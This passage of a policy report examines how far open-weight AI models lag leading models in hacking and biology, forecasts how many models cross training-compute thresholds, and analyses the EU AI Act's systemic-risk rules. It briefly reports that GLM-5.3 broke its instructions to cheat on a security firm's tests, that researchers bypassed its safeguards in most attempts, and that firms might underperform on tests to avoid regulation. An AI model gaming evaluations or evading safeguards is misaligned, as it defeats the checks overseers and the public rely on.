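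AISI summarises these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 fits this range well, but V4-Pro's lag on the simulated network must have been longer than seven months. The earlier figure comes from internal tests. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

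Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, takes the wider gap on the simulated network as a sign that open models generalise less well than their scores on short tasks suggest. AISI is more cautious, because it has only a few ranges and because a model that stalls halfway may lack either the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan.

Both open models were cheaper to run than the Opus models. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

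AISI's comparison did not establish whether followers could match the jump Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, which was among the largest AISI had seen. The first test came within weeks, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the American leaders. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leaders. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times.

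The same assessment used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, but these scores include credit for partial progress. The final stage is an exploit that lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 reached that stage for none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models reached it for 20 on average. Kimi K3 would therefore have crossed the threshold in a fixed-hazard law with H set at a score of 30%, but not in one with H set at a finished exploit.

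Two months later, another follower's model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, could build complete, working exploits on its own, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). Their employer, Anthropic, had announced the same ability in Mythos Preview five months earlier. The researchers also used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this conclusion, but independent measurements also show a lag of months rather than years. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis by Barry for Epoch AI, places GLM-5.3 where the best closed models stood six to seven months earlier.

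GLM-5.3's test scores should be read with caution. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which the model broke its instructions, although it succeeded at multi-stage attacks in a separate evaluation. Practical results are stronger evidence of its ability. Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to produce working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each, according to the organization's *Open-weight models*.

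An earlier Irregular evaluation comes closest to measuring how quickly one fixed level of capability spread. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests. Closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model released that July, has since done so too, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Well under a year passed between every evaluated model scoring zero and an open-weight model solving some of the tests.

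### Why one lag cannot stand in for another

Kimi K3 completed no exploits on ExploitBench, but in the same month it beat every American model at front-end coding, the building of the visible part of websites and apps. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it came out ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests by the evaluator Arena. Open models were about seven months behind on a different Epoch AI test, which uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

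Estimates differ on whether followers are further behind in hacking than in general. Epoch AI's figures suggest that they are, with a lag of six to seven months in hacking and four months overall. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest the opposite, with the model four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. The two organisations used different tests and looked at different models, so it isn't safe to assume that either pattern will hold for the next release.

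A developer can also choose to fall further behind in one capability. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot said in October it had reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. So although the model was only 64 days behind overall, it may be much further behind in hacking. It is uncertain how long this larger gap will last, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further.

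Some of the harm these tests are meant to anticipate has already begun. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers used cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models, so open weights alone do not explain the rise. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel.

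Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. He adds that the strain on incident responders looks like a sign that the system is working. Defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws, and the lag gives them time to prepare.

### Biology

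Leading developers began to apply stronger safeguards against biological misuse in 2025. Anthropic did so in May with Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July with ChatGPT agent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards in 2025 for the same reason.

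Open-weight models soon matched Opus 4 in general capability. Opus 4 scores 143.4 on Epoch AI's index. Alibaba released the weights of a Qwen3 model that scores 145.8 on 25 July 2025, nine weeks after Opus 4's release. Before the end of the year, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai had each published the weights of a model that scores higher than Opus 4. The differences are within the margin of error, but since all four developers had a model with a higher score, at least one had probably caught up.

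That index measures general ability, though, and there is little evidence on biology itself. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 91% on GPQA Diamond, a science test that mixes biology with chemistry and physics, level with Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly below GPT-5.5's 96%. But the test barely distinguishes the strong models, since they all score above 90%, and answering exam questions is very different from guiding a novice through laboratory work.

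CAISI also sent the models sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models tested. The test measured whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct, so the results are evidence of weaker safeguards, not of greater ability. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can also remove its tendency to refuse.

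This evidence does not support an estimate of the biological lag comparable to AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months. Measuring that lag would require giving leaders and followers the same tests of dangerous biological ability, and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 included no such tests. Anthropic never established that Opus 4 had crossed the company's danger level, only that it could not rule this out. A follower with a similar general score might be above or below that level, and its developer would need to run its own biological tests to find out.

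## How many models does each kind of threshold catch over time?

Two forecasts from spring 2025 projected that about 24 to 30 models would have been trained with more than 10^26 operations by the end of 2026, up from one or two when the forecasts came out. In both forecasts, the number keeps growing quickly. A threshold that rises with the largest training run would instead catch roughly the same number of new models every year.

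### From total compute to a number of models

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start by forecasting the total compute that developers will devote to AI, which they consider relatively easy to predict. They estimate that it will grow 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two rates. Training compute across the notable models in Epoch AI's database grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while a separate forecast of chip supply and use gives 3.4-fold. They give the lower rate three times as much weight, a choice they call subjective.

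Next they allocate part of the compute to training models for release, using a share of 40% for 2025 and 2026 and 30% for 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to research experiments and running models. These shares are uncertain, and in one Epoch AI model, training's share in 2024 was 90%.

The third step spreads the training compute over models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, the models in each size band together used about ten times as much compute as those in the band ten times smaller. Each model in the larger band also used about ten times as much, so the two bands held similar numbers of models. Kumar and Manning assume that this pattern will continue. They must also assume what share of a year's training compute goes to the largest run. GPT-3 used 46% in 2020 and Google's Minerva used 15% in 2022, so they allow a range centred on 5% to 50%.

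Finally, a program draws models at random from each band until it has used up the band's compute, and counts those above each threshold. Repeating this a thousand times gives a median and a 90% interval. The table gives the total number of models released by each date, with the interval in brackets.

| Training compute above | End of 2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 23 (18–27) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
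| 10^26 | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning also make forecasts for a "frontier-connected" threshold, which catches every new model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. The median forecast stays at 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. A margin of about a factor of three catches 6 to 8 models a year, and a margin of about a factor of 30 catches 20 to 24.

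The figure of 15 covers one year's releases, while 165 covers every release since GPT-4 in 2023, so comparing them directly would be misleading. The medians imply about 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028, roughly three times as many as the frontier-connected threshold would catch that year.

As a check, Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020–2023, and every true count fell inside the method's interval. This is weak evidence for the method, because it was based on patterns from those same years and its intervals are wide. In 2021, for example, developers released 19 models within a factor of ten of the largest training run, which fell inside the interval even though the method's median was 9.

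### Why one number stays level and the others climb

If every tenfold band holds the same number of models, a short formula reproduces most of these results. Let M be the compute of the year's largest run, s the share of that year's training compute that the run uses, and X the threshold. The number of new models above X in that year is then about

N = ln(M/X) / s.

The logarithm gives the number of bands between the threshold and the largest run. A smaller share s leaves more compute for other large models.

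If the threshold is one tenth of the largest run, M/X is 10 every year, so N is 2.3/s no matter how fast compute grows. When s is 16%, the middle of the assumed range on a logarithmic scale, N is about 14, close to the paper's median. The count is steady because compute is assumed to stay about as concentrated as before. If the largest run's share fell by half, N would double.

Under a fixed threshold, M/X grows 4.1-fold a year, so the number of new models above the threshold rises by about nine each year. The paper's medians are consistent with this: 22 new models above 10^25 in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48 in the following three years. The cumulative total grows by more models each year but by a smaller percentage.

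Kumar and Manning did not forecast how many models a threshold that holds capability fixed would catch, but the formula can give a rough estimate. Such a threshold has to fall each year by the factor a, the annual gain in algorithmic efficiency. In the example below, all three thresholds start at one tenth of the largest run, s is 16% and a is 3.

| Year | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run | New models above a fixed compute threshold | New models above a threshold that falls threefold a year |
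|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 1 | 14 | 23 | 30 |
| 2 | 14 | 32 | 46 |
| 3 | 14 | 41 | 61 |

By the third year, a law that followed a fixed level of capability would catch over four times as many new models as one that followed the leaders. A fixed compute threshold would miss about a third of the models that the falling threshold catches. If a is 10, which is Ho's best guess, the last number would be about 84 instead of 61. These figures all assume that developers train from scratch and that models remain evenly spread across the bands, so they are a better guide to the direction of change than to a regulator's workload.

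### Epoch AI's projection and the models counted so far

Epoch AI used a different method for its May 2025 projection. It first projected the compute of the largest training run from investment in hardware, the price of computation and the length of the run. It then estimated how far below that run other models would fall, based on the pattern since 2010, and assumed that the yearly number of notable models with known training compute would grow by 18% a year.

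The median result was about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. In the conservative scenario, where investment in the largest computing cluster levels off at $30 billion, the counts were about 10 and 61. In the aggressive scenario, where that investment reaches $1 trillion and many developers keep up, they were about 80 and 528.

Epoch AI's median for the start of 2027 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both projections extrapolate from the same database, so their agreement adds little confidence. The projections differ more on models near the frontier. In Epoch AI's median scenario, 11 notable models in 2030 are trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run, and the number is growing by 11% a year. The other two scenarios have 3 and 56. The number of models a frontier-relative threshold catches might therefore be less stable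 than Kumar and Manning's medians suggest.

Epoch AI has also published a list of models that it believes used at least 10^25 operations. In June 2025 the list had 33 entries, about as many as Kumar and Manning's medians imply for that date. It still had 33 in late November 2026, but by then it was out of date and lacked xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI elsewhere describes as having the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The unchanged total therefore does not mean that developers stopped training models of this size, and it cannot confirm or refute the forecast of 77 by the end of 2026.

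Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Adding Grok 4 makes three models from two companies, far short of the 24 to 30 models forecast for the end of 2026.

Secrecy probably explains much of the difference. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the length of training for several of their most resource-intensive models, so outsiders have to guess how much computation the training took. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on LessWrong, suggests 1.3 × 10^27 operations for a leading model of 2026, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as well. If that is right, the largest training run of 2026 was more than twice the size of the largest one on Epoch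 AI's record.

But part of the shortfall may be real. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the disappointing release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 strengthened doubts about ever-larger pre-training runs. Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Both forecasts rely on trends from before companies shifted so much effort to post-training. If pre-training runs grew more slowly than expected, fewer models would have passed 10^26.

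The lower threshold is less sensitive to such a slowdown, because 10^25 operations is now a modest training run for a leading company. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the following months.

### Many models, fewer firms

Twelve developers made the 33 models on Epoch AI's list. OpenAI made eight, Google six and Anthropic five, for a total of 19. The other nine developers, including Meta, Mistral, Huawei and the oil company Aramco, made one or two each.

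The number of developers covered falls quickly as the threshold rises. The table applies four thresholds to the list as it stood in June 2025. The table gives ranges because eight entries, all from OpenAI or Google, have no numerical estimate.

| Training compute of at least | Models | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 33 | 12 |
| 2 × 10^25 | 16–24 | 8 |
| 5 × 10^25 | 6–14 | 5 |
| 10^26 | 2–10 | 2–4 |

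The five developers at 5 × 10^25 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) lists the same five as having the most computing power in 2025–2026 (xAI appears under its newer name, SpaceXAI), though Epoch AI acknowledges that it knows the American industry best.

For a law that places duties on developers, the number of firms often matters more than the number of models. If one firm releases four models in a year, the regulator may have four sets of test results to read, but it still has only one company to supervise and one safety plan to review. The 165 models forecast by the end of 2028 would come from 60 developers if each had as many models as the average developer on the 2025 list, but from only 12 if the companies on that list released about 14 each.

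Figures for notable models of every size suggest that repeat releases by the same developers will account for much of the growth in the number of models above a compute threshold. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models in 2025, including 19 from OpenAI, 12 from Google, 11 from Alibaba and 7 from Anthropic. The yearly total fell from 119 in 2023 to 98 in 2024, although late additions to the database may raise the newest figures. The number above a threshold can grow while the total shrinks, because established firms' ordinary releases become large enough to pass the threshold.

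The totals also depend on what counts as one model. In its projection, Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as a single model because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. A regulator that counted every post-trained version separately would list many more models from the same firms.

### What the lists miss

Epoch AI calls a model notable if it advanced the state of the art, attracted many citations or over a million monthly users, cost more than $1 million to train, or had historical significance. Large models usually qualify, but smaller ones often don't. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 operations, and it considered only 156 of them notable. Projections based on notable models therefore miss more models as a fixed threshold falls further behind the frontier. They also leave out models that developers never reveal.

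Errors in estimating compute can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI may infer training compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It gave an estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 operations for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which actually used 7.9 × 10^24. Epoch AI also identified 22 models that it believed were below 10^25 operations but could not confidently rule out as being above it.

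Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, explains that the least certain estimates may be wrong by a factor of 31 in either direction. If an estimate in that category is 10^26, the true value could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27, a range that includes both thresholds used in current laws.

Even with better estimates, these totals would leave out capable models trained with relatively little compute. DeepSeek-R1 trailed the best closed models by only a few months at release, but neither it nor any Alibaba model is among the 33 on the list. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o3-mini and o4-mini, probably used less than 10^25 operations. Firm C's model, which was distilled with little compute, would be missing from every forecast in this field, no matter how many firms copied its method.

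## Which target does the EU's systemic-risk regime track?

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A provider is anyone who develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Act defines the category by comparison with the most advanced models, so its target is mostly frontier-relative. But the numerical threshold that determines most cases dates from 2023, and much of the required safety work concerns specific risks, such as help with biological weapons, that remain serious however advanced the leading models become.

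### How a model enters the category

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. In the notation used earlier, this is a frontier-relative target, c ≥ F(t) − m, but the Act gives no value for the margin m. If m were zero, the definition would cover only models as capable as the best one. The plural "models" suggests a wider leading group, so applying the definition requires deciding where that group ends.

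A model has systemic risk under Article 51(1)(a) if it has high-impact capabilities. The article, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, calls for assessing these capabilities with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks. Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

The law presumes that a model above the line belongs to the category until its provider shows otherwise, but it doesn't presume that a model below the line lags behind. If a company matched the leaders with 5 × 10^24 operations, its model would meet the definition in Article 3(64), and the company would have to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. Without an agreed test of capability, though, both the company and the Commission would find it hard to establish that the model matched the leaders.

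Under Recital 111, the count includes the compute used for pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. Recitals are the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law; they guide its interpretation but impose no duties. Heim and Koessler opposed counting more than pre-training in 2024. They argued that the research linking compute to performance concerned pre-training, and that fine-tuning added little to the total and was hard to measure because many companies fine-tune the same model. The claim that fine-tuning adds little has weakened as developers have moved more of their effort into post-training.

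The Commission can also decide to put a model in the category, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Under Article 51(1)(b), it must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities, with regard to the criteria in Annex XIII. As Heim and Koessler summarise them, these include the number of parameters, the quality and amount of training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, measured capabilities, and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU's internal market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A model can therefore come under consideration because it is popular, rather than because it is advanced or dangerous.

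Under Article 52 (consolidated text as of July 2026 in the European Commission's *Article 52*), a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that its model will meet it. This duty can arise before training ends, because developers plan their compute in advance. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

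### Does the definition move with the leaders?

Heim and Koessler distinguish three options for setting a compute threshold. It can cover only models beyond the current frontier, as the US threshold of 10^26 operations did in 2023. It can also cover models at the frontier, or it can extend to models below it. In July 2024, they put the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and concluded that the EU had chosen the second option.

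They also argue that Article 3(64) refers to whichever models are at or above the frontier at any given time, because the article contains no date. If the legislators had meant the best models at the time of writing, or on the day the Act took effect, they would have had to specify that date for legal certainty. They conclude that the 10^25 threshold must move with the frontier.

The May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 tied its capability test to performance "in 2024", which shows how easily a legislature can specify a fixed level when it wants one. The EU's legislators included no such phrase. The omission suggests that they did not intend a fixed level, but it is not conclusive on its own.

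The definition of systemic risk also suggests a frontier-relative target. Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, and the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, describe systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Suppose the leading developer's model is the first that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. That risk is specific to the most advanced models. Two years later, dozens of ordinary models can do the same. The public is in more danger, but the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced models, so a provider could argue that it is no longer systemic under the Act. A court might avoid this result by reading "specific to" as "arising from", but it would then have to decide which level of capability the risk arises from, and the Act doesn't specify one.

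The Commission adopted the frontier-relative interpretation in early 2025. Its Q&A document, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, classifies a model in the systemic-risk category if it is among the most advanced "at that point in time" or has an equivalent impact. The document also says the Commission may update the threshold so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models".

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider above the threshold can contest its classification by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones, or that it presents no systemic risk for some other reason. A provider can therefore base its case on how far ahead its competitors are, without proving that its own model is harmless.

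Other passages fit a fixed-hazard target better. Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risk that do not depend on how a model ranks against others, such as lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models. Recital 111, in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, calls for thresholds and benchmarks that are "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. The European Commission expects the category to change as society adapts to more advanced models, a factor that a purely frontier-relative rule would leave out. It also acknowledges that some models behind the state of the art may pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or scaffolding, the added software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks.

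Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary for them to "reflect the state of the art", and gives algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of relevant developments. Heim and Koessler suspect that the second example rests on a misunderstanding, because cheaper chips let more companies afford a run of 10^25 operations but don't make the resulting model more capable. That objection holds if the threshold is supposed to mark a level of risk. But Heim and Koessler themselves interpret the definition as tracking the leading developers, and on that reading the example makes sense, because cheaper computation lets those developers train with more of it and the threshold has to rise to keep up.

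On balance, the frontier-relative interpretation is stronger. The passages about danger explain why the EU worries about the most advanced models, but none of them sets a level of danger at which a model enters the category. However, the guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

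### What a covered provider has to do

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties, including adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text, although exceptions are possible. If a model has systemic risk, Article 55 also requires its provider to evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Providers that release their weights under an open-source licence can be exempt from some of the ordinary duties, but not if the model has systemic risk.

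The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, written by independent experts, turns these broad requirements into specific measures. Its safety and security chapter concerns only what the European Commission calls the "limited number of providers of the most advanced models" that Article 55 covers.

Rank matters much less within that chapter. The chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the signatory must define tiers based on what the model can do and explain which safeguards it will apply at each tier. A tier for biological weapons might begin where a model gives substantial help to someone with basic training. Whether a model reaches that tier depends on its own abilities, so it stays there when a competitor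 releases a better one. For the companies it covers, the Code therefore works much like a fixed-hazard rule with a separate H for each risk, though each company proposes its own values.

Heim and Koessler had recommended tying safeguards to test results in this way before the Code existed. But some of the Code's requirements apply whatever the evaluations find. Commitment 8 concerns who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a provider must allocate four roles (oversight of risk, ownership of it, support and monitoring, and assurance), give the people in those roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. These organisational duties would suit a leading developer with no dangerous model yet as well as a follower that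 has one.

Companies that don't follow the Code must persuade the Commission that their alternative way of complying is adequate. Following the Code doesn't guarantee compliance. Only following harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, creates a legal presumption that a company has met its obligations. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updates.

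The Act therefore requires companies to look for dangers mainly in models that have already qualified as advanced. If a model falls outside the systemic-risk category, Article 55 does not require the company to find out whether it could help someone make a weapon, even if it could.

### A capability test, and the choice of a reference model

The Act's definition concerns capability, so the Commission could measure it directly. Its scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, recruited 15 outside experts to work on this and related problems between September 2024 and June 2025. They produced six studies, including one on compute thresholds, one on when a modified model counts as a new one, and one on reach as a criterion for systemic risk (European Commission, 2025).

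*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) is the study that bears most directly on Article 3(64). Its method combines several benchmark results into one score and compares it with the score of a chosen reference model. The study's conclusions are not the Commission's.

The first step is a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The regulator standardises each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by a scale factor, so that a test with widely scattered results does not dominate the rest. It then applies principal component analysis, a statistical method that looks for the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. Models that do well on one broad test usually do well on others, so this combination, called the first principal component, can serve as a measure of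 general capability. A model's score is

Score = Σ p_i · (x_i − m_i) / s_i

where x_i is its result on benchmark i, m_i and s_i are that benchmark's mean and scale factor, and p_i is the benchmark's weight in the first component.

The study works this out for more than 30 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science), the hardest level of MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). With each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula becomes

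Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25.

The reference model in the example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. A model with results of 70%, 50%, 55% and 90% would score 1.25 and so count as having high-impact capabilities. If its result on GPQA Diamond were 40% instead, it would score 0.93 and fall just short. A model with perfect results would score 4.90.

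To save money, the regulator would apply the tests in stages. In the study's illustration, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further testing. The next stage uses GPQA Diamond and MATH, with minimum scores of 40% and 45%, and only models that pass go on to the more expensive tests, which may include long programming tasks. Companies might deliberately do badly to avoid regulation, but Hobbhahn and colleagues expect the embarrassment of a low public score to discourage that. They recommend that the regulator's own result take precedence if the regulator gets much better performance with the same methods.

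Which target the formula tracks depends on the choice of reference model. Suppose the regulator applies the formula to the five invented firms, treating their capability scores as its output. If the reference model scores 80, the test covers A, B, C and E. If it scores 90, the test covers only A and B. The threshold would be a fixed capability level if the regulator kept the first reference model permanently, and frontier-relative if it always picked a model ten points behind the leader.

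Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the regulator to choose the reference model on legal, policy and risk grounds, but their advice on updates would in effect make the threshold track the frontier. They recommend reviewing the benchmarks, thresholds and test procedures every six months. At each review, the regulator would set the threshold between the weakest model it still counts among the most advanced and the strongest one it does not. As the threshold rose, some models would drop out of the category. They call lowering the threshold "counter-intuitive" because models keep improving.

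Frequent reviews need not have this effect. Benchmarks become saturated (the study treats one as saturated once the three best models are within a percentage point of the maximum), so even a regulator with a permanent reference model would have to replace tests. It could keep GPT-4o as the borderline case by running it on the new tests and recalculating its score. Eventually, though, tests hard enough to separate the newest models might be so hard that GPT-4o and much weaker models would all score close to zero.

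GPT-4o is also an odd example for a definition that refers to the most advanced models, because OpenAI's own o3 was well ahead of it by the time the study appeared. The study offers o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 as alternatives in a simplified version of the method, and either would have set a stricter test.

Even with a permanent reference model, the score would measure general capability, not any particular danger. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that programming tests are weak evidence of biological ability. The method would still improve on the compute threshold in one respect, since it could identify capable models trained with very little compute.

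### The dispute over 10^25

When EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, the most capable models on the market had been trained with 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so the threshold was at least one fifth of the largest run. By the end of 2026 it was about one fiftieth of the largest training run in Epoch AI's estimates, and perhaps less than a hundredth of the largest one in existence. The threshold once caught models at the frontier, but now it also catches a wide range of models below it. Heim and Koessler described catching such a wide range as a very cautious policy, with a large margin of safety and the greatest chance of burdening companies whose models later prove harmless.

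In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany were pushing the Commission to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, supported revising it and adding a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Commission, which can change the threshold by a delegated act (a kind of secondary legislation), planned to brief member states in September. It preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify the EU's digital rules.

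Supporters of a revision do not necessarily want to raise the threshold. If companies could easily rebut the presumption, a lower threshold would be more tolerable, because those with harmless models could get out of the regime. The Act already lets a provider contest its classification, but the word "exceptionally" in Article 52(2) suggests that legislators did not expect many to succeed.

The growth rates given earlier show how much it matters whether the threshold is adjusted up or down. Suppose that 10^25 was right in July 2024, when it marked the lower edge of the frontier in Heim and Koessler's account. If the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, a threshold that keeps the same position relative to the leaders would be about 4 × 10^26 by December 2026. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a threshold that holds capability at the July 2024 level would by then be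 about 7 × 10^23. That is only seven times the 10^23 at which the guidelines start to treat a model as general-purpose, and it would fall to 10^23 in less than two more years. If compute remained the trigger, a threshold tied to a fixed level of capability would then put nearly all general-purpose models in the systemic-risk category.

France and Germany therefore asked for a change in the direction the Act's definition implies, even though they had an economic motive. Heim and Koessler accept that relieving smaller companies and overstretched regulators can justify a higher threshold, but they add that raising it for that reason means accepting more risk to society, because the models no longer covered are no safer than before.

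By April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update. Bertuzzi saw the issue as an early test of how well the Act could adapt to the market while remaining predictable for companies. Delay is attractive to the Commission because any new number would disappoint either the governments that want fewer companies covered or the people who worry about capable models with small training runs. But Article 51(3) requires an update "when necessary", and the Commission itself says the threshold should single out the most advanced models, which a threshold fifty times lower than the compute of the largest training run doesn't do.

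The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the law's main effects as later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, new prohibitions, a broader legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. None of these changes the compute threshold, and by early December there was no public sign of a delegated act that would.

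### Since enforcement began

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. That includes any of the 33 models on Epoch AI's June 2025 list that their developers offered in the EU.

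The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. According to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), the requests reportedly went to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the Commission did not publish the full list. The AI Office must have its own working list of systemic-risk providers to know whom to send the additional questions.

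Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to protection for trade secrets, and to keep it up to date. No such list appears to have been published by early December 2026. The Commission's pages on Article 52 and on its guidelines also name no model that it has designated by decision. An unofficial website's report of a designation in May 2026 is unconfirmed. Most likely, providers have entered the category through the compute presumption and their own notifications. The Commission has probably not yet used its power to designate models by decision, which could cover a dangerous model trained with little compute.

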